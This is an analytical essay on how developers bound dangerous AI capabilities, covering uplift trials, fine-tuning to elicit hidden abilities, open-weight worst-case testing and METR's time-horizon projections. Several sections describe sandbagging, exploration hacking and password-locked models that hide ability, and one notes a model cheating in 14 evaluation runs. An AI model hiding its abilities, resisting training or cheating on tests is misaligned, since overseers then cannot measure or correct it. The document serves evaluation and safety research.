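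One reasonable reply, which Barnett and Thiergart also give, is that a state that already employs excellent hackers may gain little from spending heavily to elicit the capabilities of a model that is no better than they are. The claim of inability would then rest on how little the model adds, and the quality of the testers' elicitation would matter less. But this reply fails if the model is better than the state's own experts, or if it lets the state automate attacks cheaply at very large scale, which even a model below expert level might do.

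The software around the model may become the most important part of the comparison. Anthropic expects that as AI-assisted hacking spreads, the scaffolding attackers build will distinguish the most dangerous of them better than the techniques they ask a model for. It cites an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025 as an early case. If this is right, testers who use only a standard agent may match what most attackers can do but not what the most dangerous can.

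The testers' advantage also depends on attackers not having the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Attackers who have the weights can run the model without monitoring, remove its refusals and train it further. Barnett and Thiergart say that open or leaked weights give attackers essentially the same advantages as testers. They report that experts believe determined states could already steal the weights of frontier models. An inability argument that relies on the testers' better access therefore also needs an argument that the company can protect the weights, at least from the attackers named in the claim.

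New methods are a problem even when the weights are secure. The set A grows after release, as people invent scaffolds, share prompts and connect models to new tools. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can repeat its tests with the new methods and restrict access if the scores rise too far. Once it has published the weights, it can still repeat the tests, but it can't recall the copies. Goemans and colleagues therefore say that a safety case for an open model needs more foresight about future risks. The testers would have to outdo both today's attackers and everyone who works on the model later, and it is hard to see how they could show this without a very large margin.

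None of this puts an upper bound on what a model could do on its own initiative. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned system might use abilities that no human tester has elicited, so being better at elicitation than human attackers is no longer the right standard for testers.

### What a null result in an uplift trial can bound

Developers can also measure directly how much a model helps people. In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI and compare how many succeed. A null result, meaning a difference that is not statistically significant, does not by itself support a claim of inability, since a trial with six participants would almost never find a significant difference, however dangerous the model. The upper bound on the model's effect is the upper end of the confidence interval, which is the largest effect still reasonably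 compatible with the data.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

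Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting novices' success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half. A developer could cite this trial to rule out a tripling of the success rate, but not a doubling.

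The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both pairs imply that AI roughly doubles the success rate, which the confidence interval doesn't exclude. But the trial gives strong evidence against the predicted rates. With 4 successes in 77, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate for such people with AI is below about 11.5%. The uplift can't exceed that rate, so it is also below about 11.5 percentage points, which for this trial is a more informative bound than the one on the ratio.

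Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper end matches the earlier one by coincidence). People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These results probably mean that AI helped a little and that the trial was too small to measure how much.

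None of these figures bounds the risk of an outbreak. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Converting uplift to risk requires judgement, and the confidence interval doesn't cover errors in that conversion.

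Some features of such trials can make the bound too low. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees worried that people in the group without AI would secretly use it, which is much easier than obtaining a trial drug. This would raise that group's results and hide some of the uplift. The problem was minor in the trial by Hong and colleagues, who blocked AI tools on the study's computers. Only 4 people in the internet group reported using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

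The participants' skill with AI is a bigger concern. A trial measures what a person and a model achieve together, so it can miss much of what the model could offer a more skilled user. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although photographs of their cells might have helped a model spot problems. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found clearer signs of this on computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models alone often did better than novices using them. The large uplift also suggests that a null result in the laboratory doesn't carry over to planning and analysis.

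Models also improve. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses records from the laboratory trial to examine why people failed to assemble DNA. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, only 29 used ingredients and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the plan right may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, bad advice from the models explains part of the null result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 11.5% bound therefore applies to novices using mid-2025 models, and a developer could not reuse it for a current model.

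In RAND's cyber trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people three series of simulated attacks, each running from the first break-in to the final goal. Half of the participants could use leading models as chatbots. The uplift in completing a whole series was generally not significant, and almost nobody finished the harder series with or without AI. Half of the people with AI had requests refused. The result therefore applies to models with safeguards, and an inability argument can't rely on those safeguards.

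RAND then gave the same challenges to newer models working as agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved all of them, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with stalled processes. Because RAND changed both the models and how they were used, the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. It does support the template's advice to test a model as an agent as well as an assistant, since tests of people chatting with a model may reveal little about what it can do when it acts for them.

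METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and quicker tests in between, at least for models whose safeguards the company can still tighten after release. Even this schedule may be too slow, because RAND's trial ended in January 2026, and by April anyone able to install Claude Code could solve challenges that nearly all of the trial's participants had failed.

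## Can further training bring out everything a model can do?

Most of the tests described so far change only the prompt, the software or the budget. Testers who have the weights can also fine-tune the model itself, which means training it further on a narrower set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model demonstrations (worked examples of the task) and adjust the weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

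A tester searching for a good prompt has to guess what will work, whereas a training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the chance of a good answer, then adjusts all the weights to raise that chance. The testers therefore don't need to know why the model was doing badly, because training discourages wrong answers whether they come from a clumsy prompt or deliberate sandbagging. If the score is still low afterwards, that is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than a hundred failed prompts would be. In the inequality S + g < D, fine-tuning raises the testers' best score S towards what attackers could reach, so the developer has to guess less of the margin g.

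To check whether further training brings out everything a model can do, researchers need models with a hidden ability whose size they already know. They rarely find such models, so they build them.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that do a task well only when the prompt contains a specific password. They used the password to measure each model's full ability, then tried to recover that ability by fine-tuning without the password. The main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining bugs and answering multiple-choice exam questions. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024.

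On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a single letter contains much less information than a whole worked solution. Training on one subject also recovered hidden performance in others, even when each had its own password, but it worked poorly when the demonstrations came from a subject in which no performance was hidden.

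The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from a weaker model ended up better than that model but often well below their own full ability, however many demonstrations they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous skills, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

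Later work on similar models also favoured fine-tuning. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared fine-tuning with other methods, including prompts with worked examples. In their summary of that work in *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues say that fine-tuning was generally the most effective method.

### An auditing game

In these experiments, the researchers knew that the models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test run by the AI Security Institute and its partners. A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, hid some of their ability. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

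In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried many prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that only Cedar should be deployed.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune. For each test it tried, the team trained the model on one correct solution by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password, and the team correctly concluded that Cedar was sandbagging. But the team's result was still only two out of five.

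One of the team's mistakes shows how training on the wrong task can give false reassurance. Oak hid its ability only on hacking exercises that used tools, and the team ran out of time to train on those. Before it had any training results, the team was 93% confident, correctly, that Oak was sandbagging. It then trained Oak on other tests, saw no improvement in hacking, and lowered its estimate to 49%. After the game, the researchers found that one hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. A developer who wants to bound hacking ability therefore has to train on hacking.

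The method also led the blue team to suspect harmless models. One model, Baobab, gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions after a single demonstration, so the team repeatedly and wrongly accused it of sandbagging. Such mistakes don't affect an upper bound, which requires only the best score the model reaches, whether or not it was sandbagging before. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers fine-tune on the tested task to remove any sandbagging, and put less weight on detecting it.

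Training models to stop refusing requests cut refusals almost to zero, but neither sandbagging model recovered, and most scores declined. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that answers every request is performing as well as it can. The decline is a reason to test both the original and the trained model and use the higher score.

Ten models (including five from a trial game) and one blue team are too few to estimate how often one demonstration would be enough. Cedar and Oak also came from the same base model, so the result may not hold for other base models.

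### When good demonstrations are missing

The blue team could get correct solutions from a stronger model, but the developer of the world's strongest model has no stronger one to use. People can write demonstrations for many tasks, but not for skills beyond their own. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) cites a report that only the very best human experts still outdo Claude Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws. Very few people could show such a model how to do better, and for novel attacks there may be no one who could.

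The need for skilled demonstrations is less of a problem when the danger level is low. To show that a model can't match a cybersecurity apprentice, testers need only apprentice-level demonstrations, which exist. A model with a hidden ability above that level should be able to learn to imitate an apprentice, so if it failed, that would be good evidence that it lacks the ability. The problem is most serious for claims such as "this model cannot outperform the best human attackers", because the demonstrations would have to come from those attackers or someone better.

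Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a grader, but it can reinforce only what the model tries. Suppose a model would solve a task once in 100,000 attempts and the testers run 10,000. There is about a 90% chance that every attempt fails, leaving the training with no success to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance at writing code and explaining bugs, but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked models started out so weak that they rarely found a correct solution.

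A model might also deliberately avoid good attempts, which Jang and colleagues call exploration hacking. Some of their test models kept their scores low throughout reinforcement learning that improved ordinary models. In one coding experiment, a model passed about 65% of test cases normally and about 20% when it was hiding its ability, and reinforcement learning barely changed the lower figure. Supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a smaller model then restored full performance within about 100 steps. These solutions held the model back less than the weak demonstrations did in the 2024 study, probably because the researchers had filtered out the poor ones.

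The researchers had built these models to resist training, and automated monitors could tell them apart from models that were simply weak. Jang and colleagues also found that leading models can reason about holding back if they know enough about how they are being trained, but don't seem inclined to act on that reasoning consistently. Even so, the experiment shows that a flat learning curve looks much the same whether a model can't do the task or avoids trying. An inability argument based on reinforcement learning therefore also needs evidence that the model made serious attempts.

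One remedy is to combine the two kinds of training. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026), Ryd and colleagues fine-tune on weak demonstrations and then use reinforcement learning, according to Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. This order makes sense because even mediocre demonstrations can get a model to make real attempts, which reinforcement learning can then improve beyond the demonstrators' level. Greenblatt and colleagues had already found that the combination often reached high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

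The combination still needs a grader that can recognise good work. A program can check whether an attack on a test server succeeded, but it is much harder to check whether a research plan is the best the model could have written. If nobody can judge the answers, testers have to train on tasks they can check and hope that the improvement carries over. It did for Cedar, whose hacking score rose by 17 points after a demonstration in science, but not for Oak. Taylor and colleagues add that a model might do well wherever it detects training and continue to underperform elsewhere, in which case even a full recovery during training would be little evidence of what it does in other situations.

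### How far the test models can be trusted

All the successes above involve models that researchers built to underperform, and such models may be unusually easy to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a locked model was trained specifically on the hidden skill, so that skill may be easier to bring out than one a model hides without being trained to hide it. In a toy setting, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards.

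Finke and colleagues report that several earlier kinds of test model start to reveal what they are hiding even after fine-tuning on unrelated material, such as ordinary chat answers in the style of a pirate. If almost any training has this effect, a method's success on such a model is weak evidence that it would work on one that resists. Their own newer test model is more resistant, though not to every attack.

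Fine-tuning isn't necessary to recover the hidden ability in many test models. Tan and colleagues left the weights unchanged and edited a model's internal activity at a single layer as it answered. This restored the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. The same edit failed at every layer on another kind of test model, where the concealment was spread over many layers, and they needed a different method. A method that works against one form of concealment may therefore fail against another.

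Training can also restore performance for a reason that won't apply to real sandbagging. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, fine-tuning restored the performance of models that were instructed to underperform. It did so by making them worse at following their system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), not by making them averse to sandbagging. The same training might therefore have no effect on a model that underperforms for its own reasons, without being instructed to.

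The recovered scores are still correct lower bounds on what these models can do. It is uncertain how much we can infer from a low score after fine-tuning when nobody built the model to be unlocked. The experiments give reasonable but limited support for such inferences.

### Fine-tuning an open model for the worst case

Once a company publishes a model's weights, attackers can fine-tune it themselves. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to find out what they could achieve. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, dangerous training data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then fine-tuned the model as that attacker would, using OpenAI's best reinforcement-learning methods.

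They trained the model to stop refusing and to use a web browser to answer biology questions. The released model had scored 0% on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model beat the approximate expert baseline of 20% on these questions, but remained below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI compared these results with those of o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's four internal biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two were about level.

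For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and held back the professional-level ones for the final test. The improvement was within the margin of error. No model broke into any of five simulated networks without hints. Supervised fine-tuning on successful runs, and letting the model choose among several next steps, added no more than four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which OpenAI had already worked on extensively in earlier training.

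This is stronger evidence than a refusal rate or a score for the released model. In mid-2025, few attackers could have outdone OpenAI at training its own model, so the tested methods probably covered most of what attackers could do at the time. But attackers can keep using the same weights as methods improve. Wallace and colleagues say their methods may have fallen short because their training sets were small and contained no real-world examples of previously unknown vulnerabilities, their scaffolds were simple, and an attacker could train the model on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the biology tests as probing "upper-bound capabilities" but calls the hacking scores likely "lower bounds". "Lower bounds" is more accurate for both, since each score is only the best result from the methods OpenAI tried.

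The margin was also small in biology. According to METR (2025), one of the outside reviewers, o3 was close to the High threshold and had passed the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, failing only on ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in laboratory protocols. For a model about as capable as o3, a modest gain on this kind of task might therefore have changed the verdict. The hacking margin was probably larger, because OpenAI judged all the models it had tested to be well below High.

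### What the outside reviewers objected to

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations on the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. It added training data on protocol errors, added a new protocol test whose questions were not available online, and tried stronger scaffolding. It declined to generate several answers and pick the best on every test, saying it expected little further gain. One reviewer wanted to drop ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a major gap.

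METR's main remaining objection was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. This is a serious gap in the case for an upper bound, because an outsider who doesn't know the threshold D can check how well OpenAI elicited the model's capabilities but not whether the result was low enough.

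The review was also narrow. Reviewers could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It also did not consider that an organisation with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up, might retrain the model heavily for its own work and publish the result. An attacker could then start from the start-up's version and so have a model with more training than the attacker's own budget would allow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its statement. METR says it removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request but changed none of its conclusions.

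OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, because other open models already scored at or near its level on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those other models and so underestimated them. This error is on the safe side, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But the argument bounds only the increase in risk from one release, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small increases could eventually push open models to High.

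### When training teaches a new skill

Fine-tuning can also lead evaluators to overestimate a model, by giving it an ability it didn't have. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes behaviour already within a model's reach more likely from training that extends its reach. Supervised fine-tuning can extend a model's reach if the demonstrations are good enough. Reinforcement learning sometimes only makes behaviour already within reach more likely, especially when the method keeps the model close to its starting point. Because teaching a new ability and eliciting an existing one can both raise accuracy, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal way to tell them apart.

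Some training in the auditing game seems to have taught the models something new. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking exercises after one demonstration, but its password had raised its score by only 13. The other 22 points may reflect ability that the password failed to bring out, or something the model learned from the demonstration. In a noughts-and-crosses test, most models rose to nearly 100% after training on a single game. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. That score is almost no evidence of skill at the game. Testers can avoid this kind of error by keeping the final test separate from the training material, as OpenAI did with its professional hacking exercises.

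Whether a taught skill counts as part of a model's capability depends on which elicitation methods the claim covers. If attackers have the weights, they can train the model too, so a safety case has to count what they could teach it. If the model runs only on the company's servers and customers can't fine-tune it, a score that includes taught skills overstates what they can get from it. Overstatement is a safe error for an upper bound, because if even the specially trained model stays below the danger level, the version customers use should as well. The exception is a model that learned one skill in training while still hiding another, since a gain on one test doesn't make up for an ability missed on a different one.

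The overstatement can still lead a developer to restrict or withhold a model that would have been safe to offer. Suppose the danger threshold is 30%, customers could get at most 24% from the model, and fine-tuning raises its score to 38%. The developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to reach the threshold. A developer that expects this has a reason to train less hard, so it should commit to an amount of training before it sees the results, preferably with an outside reviewer checking that it follows through.

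## What can cap capability once models pass the tests?

All the upper bounds on capability described so far start from a low score. The developer tests the model as hard as it can, adds a margin because attackers might get better results, and checks that the total is still below the danger level. This method doesn't work if the score is already so high that adding the margin would bring the total to the danger level or above it.

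Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It stated in the model's system card (the technical report published with a release) that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests of autonomy. A test is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates safe from dangerous levels of capability. Anthropic added that these tests no longer helped it rule out the degree of autonomy that would have required stronger protections.

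The high scores did not show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. Developers usually make such tests easier than the harmful task, so that failing them is evidence that a model can't do the task. A model that passes might be slightly or vastly better than the test requires.

A simplified version of METR's method shows how little a nearly perfect score reveals. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths. Suppose the curve is

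p = 1 / (1 + L/H),

where p is the chance of success, L is the time the task takes a skilled person and H is the 50% time horizon. If the longest tasks in a test take 8 hours, a model with a 40-hour horizon passes 83% of them and a model with a 160-hour horizon passes 95%. On 20 such tasks, that is about 17 successes against 19. Chance could easily produce that difference, although one model can handle tasks four times as long as the other.

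METR encountered this problem soon afterwards. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. For the next model, Mythos 5, METR (2026) picked 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound. The model did too well on them to establish one, and METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

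Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but they are slow to make. METR mostly learns how long a task takes by paying people to do it, and a single attempt at a 100-hour task takes a skilled programmer two and a half working weeks. So evaluators have also tried to get upper bounds from the pace of past progress and from the judgement of people who work with the models.

### Projecting the trend

METR used the first approach in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. The report considered two threats, AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold and AI that can acquire resources and evade shutdown without human help. Since either could arise inside a company before a release, METR tried to bound the capabilities of models OpenAI might develop over the next six months, as well as those of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

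METR first measured the model's 50% time horizon on 170 tasks, allowing up to 32 million tokens per attempt. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This was slightly above GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes and between the predictions of two trends METR had found earlier, one in which the horizon doubled every seven months and one in which it doubled every four.

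METR then extended the trend. If the horizon is H₀ at time t₀ and doubles every d months, then at a later time t it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/d).

Neither H₀ nor d is known exactly, so METR used a bootstrap, randomly resampling its data many times and estimating both from each sample. It also set t₀ 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use by then. Each sample produced a different curve, and for every future date METR took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only 2.5% of the curves exceeded. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes.

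That projection left room for much faster progress than the measured trend. Over the roughly seven months from late September to late April, a model that started at 2 hours 42 minutes would reach about five and a half hours if its horizon doubled every seven months, and about nine hours if it doubled every four. To reach 13 hours 25 minutes, its horizon would have to double about every three months. If the true starting point were 5 hours 50 minutes, a doubling time of just under six months would be enough.

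METR believed that most other reasonable ways of extending the trend would stay below 20 hours. It used 20 hours as its upper limit and argued that even this horizon was too short to enable either threat. Agents with such a horizon would still fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert over 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. They would probably also fail more than a fifth of the time at many day-long tasks. A tenfold speed-up would need almost complete automation of engineering, because people can't work ten times as fast if checking the AI's code takes more than a tenth of the time they would have needed to write it themselves. METR did not state how long a horizon would be dangerous, so readers can't tell how far below that level 20 hours is.

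### What the projection took on trust

An underestimated starting point would have made the whole projection too low, so METR looked for possible causes of an underestimate. The model did worse with the software OpenAI sells for its coding models than with METR's own scaffold. Some failures were caused by flaws in the tasks, and leaving out seven flawed tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. The model had also cheated in 14 runs, which METR had scored as failures. Counting those runs as successes and leaving out the flawed tasks gave a horizon of about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval reaching 17.4 hours.

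METR described this last result as still far from concerning. That may be right about the model as it stood, but 17.4 hours leaves very little room for six months of growth before a 20-hour limit. METR's view is better defended on the grounds that the result counts cheating as success, which is deliberately generous.

Other checks depended on OpenAI. The company assured METR that

- it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
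- the measured capabilities fitted its expectations from the scale of training, and it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results;
- it had shared every technique and internal tool known to improve performance drastically;
- it did not rely on the model for critical safety work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

OpenAI also supplied confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit, which METR assumed was true without verifying it. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report, although METR says their review changed none of its conclusions. METR warns the public not to rely on the exercise as robust formal oversight. The upper bound therefore depends on statements from a company with an interest in the result, and outsiders cannot check the confidential ones.

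### Benchmarks as rough upper bounds

METR treats benchmark results as rough *upper* bounds on what agents can do in the real world, even though each score is a lower bound on what the model can do on the benchmark. It bases this on experience with earlier systems. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. Experienced open-source developers got little or no benefit from AI tools in early 2025, when the models' time horizons were already about an hour.

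Such a gap is plausible, since a benchmark task usually has a clear goal and nobody working against the agent. But it is a pattern seen in past agents, and it could narrow. In a later METR survey, 349 technical workers estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, though METR sees reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The pattern is also a poor guide to harms where the real task closely resembles the test. Someone attacking a badly defended server may face a problem about as tidy as a hacking exercise, and may have a better scaffold than the testers did.

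A benchmark also can't set an upper bound on capability beyond the range it can measure. METR estimated that range with a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent got on each task. This agent had a time horizon of about 10 hours on the full set of tasks, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the flawed ones. These figures are on the high side because they combine every agent's luckiest results. If a real model had reached the projected 13 hours 25 minutes, METR might barely have been able to measure it.

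### How the projection turned out

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) collects METR's published results as of late March 2026. Those results and the later one for Mythos Preview allow a partial check.

| Model | Developer | Measured 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 2.7 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | about 5.9 hours |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | about 5.8 hours |
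| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55) |

OpenAI's measured models reached less than half of the projected maximum, so the bound appears to have held. But the check is incomplete, because the 60-day allowance meant the April figure was supposed to cover models that OpenAI had built but would not release until about June, and the list of measured models stops in March. METR also added some tasks to its suite in the meantime, so the results are not on exactly the same scale.

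Anthropic's models don't count against the projection, because METR estimated the growth rate from OpenAI's models alone. But 13 hours 25 minutes would have failed as an industry-wide limit in March, because of Mythos Preview. It is also impossible to tell whether that model was within the 20-hour limit, since its interval extends far above 20 hours.

The projection was meant to support the claim that AI would not speed up research tenfold, and that claim has held up better. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times in autumn 2026, and possibly by as much as 3. That estimate is for a different company, several months later and with stronger models, but it is still well short of ten. METR's choice of danger level seems to have been cautious enough to make up for some of the uncertainty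 in the projection.

### When the trend breaks

METR had said that it could not rule out a significant break in the trend, from a breakthrough in algorithms or an especially large increase in computing. In November 2026 OpenAI published data that show such a break in one measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for 13 OpenAI models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Over six months, the old trend would have predicted a fall of 0.011, while the new rate gives 0.078.

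The break came in the middle of the six months that METR's projection covered. A bootstrap does little to account for such a break, because it draws its curves from past data. If those data contain no similar break, hardly any of the curves will, and the 2.5% of curves above the bound don't measure how likely a break is.

How much a break in the trend matters depends on how much slack the bound has. Suppose a model's time horizon starts at 2 hours 42 minutes and doubles every three months. After seven months it reaches about 13.5 hours. If the pace doubles for the last three of those months, it reaches about 27 hours, which exceeds even METR's outer limit. With a five-month doubling time, the same break takes it only to about 11 hours, still within the 13-hour bound.

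A sevenfold change in how fast the loss falls does not mean a sevenfold change in how fast capability grows. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on the second stage of training, the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability, ECI and MCI, show no matching break. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

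*gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the break, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast decline may be a one-off catch-up. That would matter for the next projection, but one made in January would still be wrong, because it depended on the old rate continuing.

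Breaks are not especially rare. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's pace of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. An extrapolation that assumes no break therefore excludes something that recently happened at both companies. A developer could include a doubling of pace in its worst case, but as the 27-hour figure shows, the resulting bound may be too high to be useful.

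Companies could instead tie the commitment to a measurement rather than a date. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, under which companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This would avoid the need to forecast how fast AI will progress, but it would require a measure that tracks danger, and Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss this way. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly after reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would not be an upper bound on capability.

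### Asking people who use the model

Most of Anthropic's automated tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members for its decision about Opus 4.6. None of them believed that better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

The staff's answers are useful evidence because they had used the model for real work, including the long and badly specified tasks that benchmarks leave out. They would be unlikely to overlook a model that could do a junior colleague's whole job. They were also asked to allow for three months of better elicitation.

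The survey is still weak evidence for an upper bound. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of staff, their unanimous answer would be compatible with up to 17% of their colleagues disagreeing. That figure limits the share of staff who hold an opinion, not what the model can do. The respondents work for the same company, probably use the model in similar ways, and may know how a "yes" would affect the release. Surveying more of them won't help if they all overlook the same ability.

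Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, judged Opus 4.6 to be far from able to fully automate research and development in key fields, and rated the risk from such automation as very low. Anthropic also hoped to develop new assessment methods as the current ones saturate. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, written with access to some unpublished material, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is an undercutting defeater, meaning that the risk may well have been very low but the published case didn't establish it.

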